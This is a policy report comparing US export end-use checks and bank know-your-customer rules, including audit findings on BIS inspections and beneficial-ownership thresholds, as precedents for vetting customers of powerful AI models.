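# Export End-Use Checks and Bank Customer Checks as Precedents for Vetting AI Customers

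## What customer vetting is and why AI companies might copy it

Customer vetting is the checking a supplier does to learn who a customer is and what the customer wants a product for. Most sellers don't need it. It is worth doing when a product is useful to almost every customer but dangerous in the hands of a few, since it would be wasteful to refuse everyone and reckless to serve everyone. The dangerous customers will lie. A buyer who wants a machine tool for a missile programme will write "car parts" on the form, just as a maker of car parts would. The vetter (whoever does the checking, such as an exporter, a licensing agency, a bank or an AI company) has to find a difference between the two buyers that is harder to fake than an answer on a form.

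Governments vet the buyers of sensitive exports. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the audit office of Congress, gives advanced semiconductors and radars as examples, and points out that the government might let an ally buy the same item that it would keep from an adversary. BIS screens licence applications against watch lists, sends officials to visit some foreign buyers, and keeps an Entity List of foreign parties. Exports to those parties need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

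Banks vet account holders because criminals, terrorist groups and people under sanctions all need to move money. The US rules come from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) explained that banks had long had no duty to know which people owned or controlled the companies that banked with them. The 2016 rule created that duty, and banks had until May 2018 to comply. Other countries adapt a common standard from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that has regularly revised its recommendations (FATF 2012), most recently in June 2026.

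AI companies have taken up the problem more recently, and for a narrower class of products: models that could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them or intruders exploit them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US government, and Anthropic offered its strongest cybersecurity model, Mythos 5, to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI called its arrangement temporary and objected to it as a long-term default. That month, Anthropic was also preparing a milder check, in which it would ask some ordinary users for government-issued identification and in some cases a selfie, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face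 New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026).

### The case for looking at the customer

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that, in biology, it does not work well enough for an AI company to refuse dangerous requests without considering who is asking. Users can get round keyword filters. Software that compares a newly designed genetic or protein sequence with those of known pathogens will miss a design that resembles none of them. And nobody can yet predict reliably from a sequence alone whether the result would be toxic or infectious. The paper therefore proposes checking whether the user deserves trust, using procedures taken from banking.

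In their example, a researcher working on influenza vaccines may have good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. If somebody who has declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes generates the same sequences, the mismatch calls for a closer look. A filter that checks only the output cannot tell these two people apart. Because a user could lie about working on vaccines, the proposal would rely on research institutions to confirm each user's identity, role and project. Institutions that vouched carelessly would lose access themselves. This suits specialised tools, whose serious users are mostly affiliated with a laboratory. It suits a general chatbot much less well because, as Feldman and colleagues also note, many people have legitimate uses for a general-purpose model but no institution to vouch for them.

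The idea of borrowing from banks is a few years older than this. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require firms that rent out computing power to identify their clients, partly to close gaps in export controls. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published similar draft rules, which Allison and Triolo (2024) described in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*. Both schemes concerned people who rent computers to train their own models. Vetting people who want to use a finished model involves far more customers and much smaller purchases.

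Advocates have tended to assume that the banking precedent worked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the step from banking to AI computing "a natural extension of its success in finance". FinCEN was more careful about its own rule, writing in 2016 that it could not quantify the benefits. Instead, it calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it cut illicit activity by 0.6%, based on an estimated $300 billion a year in US criminal proceeds. The Treasury believed the true effect would be larger. This reasoning supported trying the rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule succeeded.

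### The vocabulary

The *end user* is whoever finally uses the item supplied. For exports, BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the items, and excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries. If a hospital in another country orders a scanner through a local dealer, the hospital, not the dealer, is the end user. The *end use* is what the end user does with the item, here, scanning patients. A glossary from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR) defines end use as "a detailed description" of what the final recipient intends to do with the item, so "medical purposes" would be too vague.

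*Know-your-customer* (KYC) rules require a business to establish who a customer is before serving it. For example, a bank clerk asks to see a passport before opening an account. Banks also use the term *customer due diligence* for a wider procedure that covers the customer's owners, the purpose of the account and continued monitoring.

Many customers are companies, which have no passports, so checking identity means finding the *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. For example, a restaurant's bank account may be in the name of a company whose manager signs everything, while a silent partner owns most of the business. The silent partner is a beneficial owner. For US banks, FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) counts every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person with significant responsibility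 for running it. Indirect shares are added together. In FinCEN's example, Betty owns 20% of a customer through one company and 16⅔% through another, so the bank must identify her because she owns 36⅔% in total. Carl owns 16⅔% through a single company, which is below the 25% threshold.

A *red flag* is a fact about a customer or an order that obliges the vetter to ask more before going ahead. BIS gives exporters the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Its list also includes a buyer who turns down routine installation and training, and a request for 120-volt equipment in a country that runs on 220 volts. If the answers do not resolve the concern, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. A firm also may not protect itself by staying ignorant, for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the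 product for.

Red flags matter a great deal in both older systems, because without one the vetter may believe much of what the customer says. BIS tells exporters that they have no duty to "go behind" a customer's account of itself unless there is a red flag or the regulations expressly require it elsewhere. FinCEN requires banks to verify the identity of the people named as owners, but a bank need not investigate whether those people really are the owners unless it knows something that casts doubt on the claim. An AI company that copied the precedents faithfully would also copy this presumption of honesty.

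*Diversion* means passing something on to a user, or putting it to a use, that the vetter did not approve. A patient who collects a prescription for strong painkillers and gives half of them to a friend has diverted them, even if the pharmacist checked everything correctly.

A *go-between* is an approved customer that serves others whom the vetter has not checked. Most go-betweens are honest businesses, and trade would be hard without freight forwarders and distributors, but they keep the vetter from seeing who the end user is. BIS treats it as a red flag when an order names a freight forwarder as the product's final destination, or when a distributor with no factory orders chip-making equipment. The 2024 draft rules for cloud computing also covered resellers, firms that bundle a provider's services and sell them on.

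### Four steps

FinCEN lists four core elements of customer due diligence: identifying the customer, identifying the beneficial owners, understanding the nature and purpose of the relationship, and monitoring it. With two small changes, the list fits exports, banking and AI. The first two elements can be combined into a single identity step, and acting on what monitoring finds should be a separate step, because a vetter can notice a problem and still do nothing about it.

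| Step | Exports | Bank accounts | AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish identity | Screen the buyer against watch lists | Verify the customer and its beneficial owners | Ask for identification, or for an institution to vouch |
| Judge the stated purpose | Compare the order with the buyer's business | Build a risk profile from the purpose of the account | Decide whether the declared use justifies access |
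| Check conduct after approval | Visit the buyer after shipment | Compare transactions with the profile | Compare requests and outputs with the declared use |
| Act on the findings | Penalise the violator or add it to the Entity List | Report suspicious activity, update the profile | Hold outputs for review, suspend or end access |

The steps depend on one another. A bank uses what it learns about a customer at the start as a baseline, so it can notice if the customer begins sending money across borders for no apparent reason. Without a stated purpose, the bank has little to compare later conduct with. Feldman and colleagues argue that a vetter that checks who its users are and then stops watching will miss misuse that builds up gradually. If it watches users it has never identified, it may detect misuse without knowing who is responsible.

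### Three questions for a precedent

Goods and money behave differently from remote access to a model, so a weakness in the older systems need not reappear in the new one. Three questions help to tell whether it will:

- What does the vetter still hold after approval?
- Can the vetter withdraw access?
- Can the customer copy what it obtained, or pass it on?

If an export check fails because nobody can see what happened to the goods, that should be less of a problem for a supplier that keeps the product in its own building. If a check fails because the vetter believed a false name, none of the three answers helps much, and the failure will probably recur. AI could turn out worse where the damage depends on how easily the product spreads.

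Once an exporter has shipped a machine tool, somebody must travel to the factory to find out how the buyer is using it. A bank is better placed because payments pass through its books, but it can't follow money that has moved to another bank. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers keeps the model and can record both the requests customers send and the answers they receive. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, make a similar comparison between selling AI chips and renting them out remotely, and observe that a provider's ordinary billing already lets it monitor and control how much computing each customer uses. An AI company loses this advantage if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It then has less control than an exporter, because anyone can copy the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility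 Model (MAIAM)* (2026) therefore argues for confining the most capable systems to hosted interfaces or structured access agreements, with identity checks, logs and a means of revoking access.

A supplier's ability to withdraw what it provides depends partly on who possesses it. An exporter cannot recall a lathe, though it can refuse to service or upgrade one, and BIS lists some such requests as red flags. A bank can close an account. An AI company can cut off a customer's access, but it needs to know the relevant facts about its customers to do so selectively. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts that on 12 June 2026 BIS told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had not established its customers' nationalities and could not screen users on that basis, so it suspended both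 models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Hosted AI is harder to control than goods or money because customers can share their access and copy the output. A buyer who resells a machine tool no longer has it, and the same is true of money passed to someone else. But several people can share the password or key to an AI account, and text, computer code or a protein sequence can be copied for free. According to Just Security, the outputs of the strongest models can in some cases count as export-controlled technology themselves. Closing a customer's account does not recover outputs the customer already has. How much this matters depends on what the customer still has to do to use them. Code that exploits a software flaw may work immediately, whereas most biological designs, as Feldman and colleagues point out, have no practical effect until somebody tests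 them in a laboratory. That step provides more time and a second place to catch a misuser whom the AI company let through.

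## How the United States checks where sensitive exports end up

Suppose a company in Ohio makes jig grinders, machines that finish holes in metal to a very fine tolerance, and an aircraft-parts factory in Malaysia orders one. The factory might use the grinder on airliner parts for twenty years, or it might immediately send it on to a weapons plant in Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 includes the real case of Stanislav Romanyuk, whom a court sentenced to 33 months in prison for a money-laundering conspiracy involving a jig grinder meant for Russia.

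The Ohio company must itself check the order before shipping it, and it may need the government's permission. Afterwards, there is a small chance that an American official will visit the factory to look at the machine.

### From the order to the licence

The company begins by classifying the grinder under the Commerce Control List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of the items it regulates. According to the bureau's *Definitions of Terms*, the list has ten categories, such as electronics, sensors and propulsion systems, and each category has five groups: equipment, production and test machinery, materials, software, and technology. The grinder, a machine tool, belongs to category 2 (materials processing) and group B (production and test machinery), so its code begins with 2B. The company uses this code, together with the destination, the buyer and the end use, to determine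 whether the sale needs a licence. Some sales don't need one, in which case no official has to approve the order before the machine leaves, and only the company vets it.

The next check is the end-user statement, in which the factory declares who will use the grinder, where, and for what. BIS requires licence applicants to gather documentary evidence about a transaction and prohibits them from misrepresenting or concealing material facts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), anyone who has made such a declaration must notify BIS in writing if a material fact or an intention changes, even after delivery. If the factory promised to keep the grinder in Malaysia and later decides to sell it abroad, it breaks the rules if it does not tell BIS. This duty will not deter a buyer who lied from the start, but the statement gives BIS a written claim to compare with what an inspector finds.

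The company also compares the names in the order with the government's lists. Besides the Entity List, BIS publishes an Unverified List of foreign parties whose legitimacy it tried and failed to confirm. It also keeps an internal watch list and looks more closely at licence applications that name anyone on it. Because this screening checks names, a listed company can try to buy through another company it owns. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to cover firms at least half owned by listed parties, but later suspended it (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026).

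Then the company looks for the red flags on BIS's list. Some concern the buyer, such as having little or no business background, or offering cash for an expensive machine that buyers normally finance. Others require the seller to remember earlier customers. If a new customer shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, or asks for a product that the seller once modified for a company now on that list, the seller has to consider whether it is dealing with the same business under another name. BIS can also attribute what one employee knows to the whole firm, so a salesman's doubts about the Malaysian factory could count against the Ohio company even if he never passed them on.

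Whether the company has broken the law often depends on what it "knew", a word with a broader meaning in law than in ordinary use. The New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement explains that the export rules have since 1996 defined knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. The authorities can infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them.

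If the buyer writes that the grinder is going to Russia, the company knows. Even if nobody has mentioned Russia, the company may also "know" if the buyer gives a freight forwarder's address, turns down installation and will not say whether it plans to re-export the machine. But the company does not know that this buyer will divert the grinder just because other buyers have diverted other machines. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, under which an exporter could be liable for what a sensible person in its position would have realised, but the older wording remained in place. Under that wording, an exporter that ships despite an unresolved red flag risks having acted with knowledge of a violation.

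If the grinder needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, which processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, in an average of 62 days each. Other departments may also review an application, as the State and Defense Departments do for firearms. GAO found that State had divided its reviews among several bureaus without common guidance, which led to duplicated and inconsistent work. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as forbidding the factory to move the grinder to another site, and an inspector can later check whether the factory has complied.

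### The five steps of an end-use check

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer. BIS calls a visit before the export a pre-licence check and a visit afterwards a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting.

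Targeting means choosing whom to visit. Analysts called export compliance specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for shipments that look risky, guided by priorities that BIS sets each year. They can pick shipments that needed no licence as well as those that did. Because BIS refuses licences for high-risk items bound for Russia, specialists who work on Russia mostly look for goods that might get there through a third country, as the grinder would through Malaysia.

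The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the buyer or both, and the inspector arranges the visit with the US embassy. Before the visit, the specialist tries to get a copy of the licence with its conditions, the invoice and shipping papers, and a description or photograph of the product. American officials cannot easily inspect a Malaysian factory unannounced, but notice gives a dishonest buyer time to stage the inspection.

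The inspector is usually an export control officer, a BIS official who lives abroad and covers a region. At the factory, the officer has to find the grinder and see whether the factory is using it as agreed. The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist should enter the results in BIS's case-management system within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating. What happens next depends on the rating:

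| Rating | What the inspector found | What BIS should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the item in line with the licence and the rules | Nothing further |
| Unfavourable | Signs of unauthorised use, diversion or another violation | Put the parties on the watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The inspector could not complete the check | Put the parties on the watch list and consider them for the Unverified List |

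An unverified rating may reflect a serious violation or none at all. The factory may have refused entry because it had already sold the grinder, or it may have moved for ordinary business reasons and left no forwarding address. A favourable rating is also limited, because an officer who sees the grinder in use in Malaysia has confirmed only where it is that day.

An end-use check also requires a physical object at an address. An inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips, but the customer using them may be in another country. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued new controls on some activities of foreign data centres that involve remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

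### How many buyers BIS visits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. It carried out 1,786 after shipment and 54 before. There were about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025. Although the two years are three months apart, the figures suggest fewer than one pre-shipment check for every 500 applications, so BIS nearly always decides on a licence without having seen the buyer's premises.

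Few people carry out end-use checks. Export control officers made about 88% of them in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 such officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad, plus two agents who travelled from the United States to places the officers did not cover. Where it has no officer nearby, BIS may ask staff of the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, to make the visit. GAO pointed out that their main job is to help American companies sell abroad. An employee might introduce an American gun maker to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor in a check that could stop the sale.

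Coverage looks thinnest when set against total trade. In the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the auditors counted exports to China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years and the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for them:

| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
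| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

BIS objected to similar figures in the Russia audit, telling the auditors that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, do not need a national-security inspection. The objection is fair, so the share of *sensitive* exports that BIS checks must be higher than the share in the table. The auditors did not calculate how much higher.

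### The Russia audit

The Office of Inspector General, the Commerce Department's internal auditor, published both audits in 2026. The one on Russia and Belarus came out in May and covered fiscal 2022 and 2023, when the United States imposed strict controls after Russia invaded Ukraine. BIS's system held 2,988 end-use checks from those two years, of which 676 mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS had rated 544 of these favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). The auditors examined all 132 unfavourable and unverified checks, along with 25 favourable ones selected by judgement. They also interviewed supervisors and the eight specialists who had chosen the targets.

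Who got a visit depended a good deal on which specialist was choosing. One searched shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most did not know about or use the document that set out BIS's priorities, and none had carried out a risk assessment for their region. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked candidates in spreadsheets, work that a senior BIS official likened to "finding a needle in a haystack". They also kept no record of how they chose, so nobody can now check whether they picked the riskiest shipments. The inspector general had reported many of the same problems in 2020. BIS agreed then to write procedures, but its guides covered only how to enter data.

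The auditors reviewed 157 files and found that 111 (71%) lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in the system. I don't think this shows that inspectors skipped 71% of their work.

BIS's guidelines explicitly required only the trip summary to be in the system, and specialists produced further documents for 79 of the 111 checks when the auditors asked. The sample also consisted mostly of checks that had ended badly, so the percentage cannot be applied to all 676 checks. Still, supervisors set the final ratings from what was in the system, sometimes without photographs, emails or shipping papers that the inspector had collected. For seven checks, the specialists could find no supporting documents, not even the trip report.

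The failures after the visits are harder to excuse. BIS officials told the auditors that a specialist should put the parties to an unverified check on the watch list within days. Specialists did so in good time for 26 of the 94. They took more than a year for 23, the longest delay was 706 days, and 15 never went on the list. They added 19 parties only after the auditors had asked about them. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had produced no investigative lead. One company had not answered the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the recipient of the goods was located according to the paperwork. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

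The auditors had also planned to examine how BIS prosecutes violations, but they dropped this plan because BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it had opened relating to Russia or Belarus. A case generally takes four to five years.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It rejected a study of the cost of automated tools as redundant because it was already working on such tools. It also refused to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a numerical target would push staff to rush their inspections. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan.

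BIS also argued that the checks worked because almost 20% of the Russia-related ones, 132 in all, had ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating. The figure does suggest that specialists were finding buyers that warranted further scrutiny. But 94 of the 132 were rated unverified, meaning that the inspector had failed to establish what happened to the goods. A bad rating also does little good if it takes two years to add the buyer to the watch list.

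### The China audit

In the June 2026 audit, the inspector general examined a narrower question, whether post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved in China and Hong Kong were carried out and the results acted on. Of the 642 verifications approved between fiscal 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open months or years later. For 23 of these, nobody had made the visit. The goods involved were worth about $1.75 million and were of concern for reasons such as national security or possible military use.

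The other 76 were open mainly because a specialist had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. Half of them had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more. BIS had also failed to open investigative leads for five of the checks or put the Chinese parties to 13 of them on the watch list. It corrected both failures after the auditors raised them.

BIS management learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case-management system could not flag overdue checks, so supervisors had to open records one by one to find them. This was tedious but feasible with 642 checks in five years, and the auditors attributed the problem to weak oversight as well as old software.

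BIS agreed to both recommendations, which called for routine monitoring of open checks and regular reports to a senior official. It disputed the finding that it had "not taken adequate action" to enforce controls on China, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and it blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. The first objection has some merit, since BIS also detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal 2025, and it can do both without visiting a foreign factory. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that end-use checks are still the main way BIS verifies that buyers use exports as intended.

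### The odds of catching a repeat diverter

A low rate of inspection can still be useful, because someone who diverts goods repeatedly has to avoid being caught every time. A short calculation shows how much repetition raises the chance of detection.

Let *p* be the chance that BIS checks any given shipment, *d* the chance that a check detects diversion if there is any, and *n* the number of shipments that the buyer diverts. BIS catches a single shipment with probability *pd*, so the shipment escapes with probability 1 − *pd*. If each shipment's fate is independent of the others, all *n* escape with probability (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The chance that BIS catches the buyer at least once is therefore:

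1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

In fiscal 2024, BIS approved 174 verifications for 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong, so the chance that any one export was checked (*p*) was about 0.0097%. If inspectors never miss anything (*d* = 1) and a buyer diverts 100 shipments, the chance of catching the buyer is about 1%. The buyer would have to divert roughly 7,100 shipments before that chance reached 50%.

But specialists do not choose shipments at random. If their targeting makes a diverted shipment 50 times likelier to get a check than an average one, *p* rises to about 0.49%, and the chance of catching the buyer within 100 shipments rises to about 39%. The odds become even after roughly 140 shipments. Changing the other assumptions gives these results:

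| Assumption | Chance of detection over 100 diverted shipments |
|---|---|
| No targeting, perfect inspectors | 1% |
| No targeting, but only a tenth of exports are candidates for a check | 9% |
| Targeting makes a check 50 times likelier | 39% |
| The same targeting, but inspectors detect only half of all diversion | 22% |

The second row allows for BIS's complaint about soybeans. If nine in ten exports could never have been candidates for a check, the remaining tenth was ten times as likely to be checked. That helps a good deal, but less than good targeting does.

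The factor of 50 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the true factor, and BIS could not easily do so. Its specialists kept no record of how they chose which checks to make, and its systems cannot produce the trend analysis that its own guidelines call for. The auditors concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how well the checks improve compliance. The same 174 visits could be nearly worthless or a serious threat to a repeat diverter, depending on how well the eight or so people who choose them search their spreadsheets.

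The value of *d* is also uncertain. It falls when a visit does not take place, a buyer refuses entry or an inspector believes a staged scene. The independence assumption is too simple. One suspicious shipment should draw attention to a buyer's other orders and raise the odds of detection, but a buyer that trades under a new name may start with a clean record.

A successful check does not stop the buyer by itself. BIS still has to record the result, add the name to the watch list and examine the next application more closely. A buyer who receives one shipment a week could receive about 100 more during a 706-day delay.

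### Blue Lantern, and what an unfavourable rate measures

The State Department, rather than BIS, licenses exports of weapons and other inherently military items. It inspects the foreign parties to these sales under a programme called Blue Lantern, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) traces to 1990. The State Department office in charge, the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, says Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act requires this monitoring. Officials may check a party before State grants the licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery.

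Blue Lantern is smaller than BIS's programme. In fiscal 2025, the State Department began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, citing the department's annual report. The department closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable. Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 entities to help choose what to check, and they reviewed 173,514 possible name matches during the year.

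A case can be unfavourable without any diversion, so the 27% figure does not mean that buyers divert 27% of American arms exports. The most common reason for an unfavourable result in fiscal 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In another 29, officials had derogatory information about the foreign party or thought it unreliable. They could not confirm an order or delivery in 20 cases or the existence of the foreign party in nine, and in five the buyer had no secure storage. These add up to 118, which is more than the total number of unfavourable cases, so some cases must have had more than one reason. A buyer who refuses to cooperate may well be hiding something, and a party that does not seem to exist is alarming, but a lack of secure storage is a reason to worry about future theft. The State Department Office of Inspector General has noted that an unfavourable result can also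 follow from incomplete or inaccurate information in the application.

In fiscal 2022, the rate of unfavourable checks was far higher than the rate of confirmed diversion. State closed 226 checks and found 67 of them (30%) unfavourable, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. It documented no case of what it called potential or actual diversion, and three in which a buyer had re-exported or transferred items without permission. Counting those three as diversion, which seems reasonable, gives a confirmed rate of 1.3% of checks.

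The way officials choose which shipments to inspect also distorts the figure. Suppose that buyers divert 100 of every 10,000 shipments, or 1%. If officials target their inspections well, they might inspect 200 shipments and find that 50 were diverted. That is a quarter of their inspections, although the true rate is 1%. If better targeting lets them find 80 diverted shipments in 200 inspections the next year, the rate among inspections will rise to 40% without any change in what buyers do. The State Department found more than a third of cases unfavourable in fiscal 2024 and 27% in 2025, but this fall may mean either that buyers behaved better or that officials chose less suspicious cases to check.

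Regional rates are even less reliable because they rest on few cases. The unfavourable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the new checks in fiscal 2025.

Counts of confirmed violations, by contrast, are too low because they leave out cases that officials did not pursue. Since 2019, State has reported to Congress three end-use violations involving arms transfers to foreign governments, which it monitors separately from Blue Lantern. But GAO (2025) found that State could not show, for most of the incidents it knew about, that it had determined whether they met the legal criteria for a report.

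To estimate how often buyers divert goods, an agency would have to inspect some shipments at random. A few hundred visits would be enough to rule out a high rate. If buyers diverted 1% of shipments and inspectors always noticed, 300 random visits would have only about a 5% chance of finding no diversion. But most of those visits would go to buyers nobody suspects, and in fiscal 2022 and 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 11 officers to cover the world.

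## How banks identify and rate their customers

Suppose an import-export firm, Larkfield Trading, applies to open an account at a bank in New Jersey. Its manager, Helen, tells the bank that it imports floor tiles from Spain and exports used tractors to Kenya. If that is true, Larkfield will have good reasons to move large sums across borders every month. A money launderer would also want to move large sums across borders, and could use the same description of the business as a cover story.

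The bank's procedure comes from the Financial Action Task Force's international standard. Under Recommendation 10, governments should make banks carry out customer due diligence, starting with identifying the customer from reliable, independent documents. Under Recommendation 24, governments should ensure that accurate information on who owns companies exists and that the authorities can get it. Neither recommendation binds a bank until a government writes it into law. The United States has done this through separate regulations on identification and ownership. The EU has passed a single regulation, which entered into force on 9 July 2024 but applies only from 10 July 2027, according to the European Parliament. Its text, available on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, differs from the American rules on several points where Larkfield might have something to hide.

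### Proving that the company exists

The bank starts by collecting Larkfield's name, the address of an office or other physical location, and its taxpayer number. The US regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) then requires the bank to check enough to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It can look at documents, such as certified articles of incorporation or a business licence. It can also compare what Larkfield has told it with a public database or a credit agency's files, ask another bank for a reference, or obtain a financial statement.

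A company that claims to sell tiles can pass all of these checks without ever having sold one. Articles of incorporation prove only that someone registered the company, which a money launderer can also do.

An American bank may open Larkfield's account first and finish verifying its identity within a reasonable time afterward. The bank's written procedures must cover what the customer may do in the meantime, when to refuse an account, when to close one because verification failed, and when to send the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report. The EU regulation normally requires verification before the account is opened. A European bank can open the account early, but only if it can block transactions until it has identified the customer and its owners. The difference matters most for a customer who needs the account only once, since the money could be gone before an American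 bank notices that the papers were false.

### Who counts as an owner

The bank has to identify the people who own or control Larkfield. Under eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, Helen may fill in a form that names them and certify that it is accurate to the best of her knowledge. The bank must verify the identity of everyone on the form, and may use a photocopied passport to do so. Unless it has a reason for doubt, it checks Farah's identity but not whether she really owns 30% of the company.

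Larkfield has three layers of owners. Two companies own it directly, Alder with 40% and Birch with 60%. Dana owns 60% of Alder, and Emil owns the other 40%. Farah owns half of Birch, and a third company, Cedar, owns the other half. Goran owns all of Cedar.

To find a person's share, the bank multiplies the percentages along each chain of companies, then adds the results if there is more than one chain. Goran has 100% of 50% of 60%, which is 30%. Dana has 60% of 40%, which is 24%.

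| Person | Share of Larkfield | Must a US bank name this owner? | Must an EU bank, from July 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Goran | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Dana | 24% | No | Yes |
| Emil | 16% | No | No |

The American bank names Farah and Goran because each owns at least 25% of the company. It also names one person who runs it, here Helen. It does not name Dana, who owns 24%.

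The EU also uses a 25% threshold and multiplies stakes through layers of ownership, but it counts anyone who controls a company holding at least 25% of the customer as a beneficial owner, whatever the multiplication gives. Dana qualifies because she owns most of Alder and so controls its 40% of the votes in Larkfield, even though her share of Larkfield's equity is only 24%. The EU rule seems better here, because a launderer cares more about controlling a company than about receiving its dividends. Emil could also qualify if he had some other form of control over Larkfield, such as a veto or a side agreement.

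An American bank has to name everyone who owns 25% or more of a company, plus one person who controls it. A company needs at least five owners to keep every stake below 25%. If five partners own 20% each, for example, the bank has to name only the person in control. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives the number of beneficial owners as between one and five, counting up to four owners and the person in control.

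The EU may lower the threshold for risky kinds of company, usually to 15% or less. The European Commission has until July 2029 to decide whether any kinds need a lower threshold. At 15%, Emil would count, and a group that wanted to stay off the list would need at least seven people. Seven are harder to arrange than five, but not much harder if some are only lending their names. The section on shell companies covers how often people lend their names in this way.

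Goran could also keep his name off the American list by putting Cedar's shares into a trust. The US bank would then name the trustee, who might be his lawyer. An EU bank would have to name the person who set up the trust, the trustee, the beneficiaries and anyone else with ultimate control over it.

The US rule also exempts many customers, such as companies that file public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, state-regulated insurers and most regulated financial firms. For nonprofit corporations, a bank has to name only the person in control. These exceptions save a lot of paperwork, and other regulators already oversee many of these firms. The case for them is weakest for nonprofits, where nobody owns shares and the person with formal control may not be the one who decides where the money goes.

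### What the United States changed in 2025 and 2026

A bank could check Helen's form more reliably by comparing it with an official register of owners. Banks in the EU will have to do this from July 2027. If the form and the register differ in a way that matters, the bank must generally report the difference to the register within 14 days. The company also supplies the information in the register, so someone who tells the same lie in both places may still avoid detection. But they have to keep the lie consistent, and the authorities will have a record of it.

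The US Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to report their owners to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in a final rule in August 2026. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the change takes away a database banks had hoped would help them check their customers. FinCEN also plans to delete what American companies have already reported. A group of states has sued to overturn the rule and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

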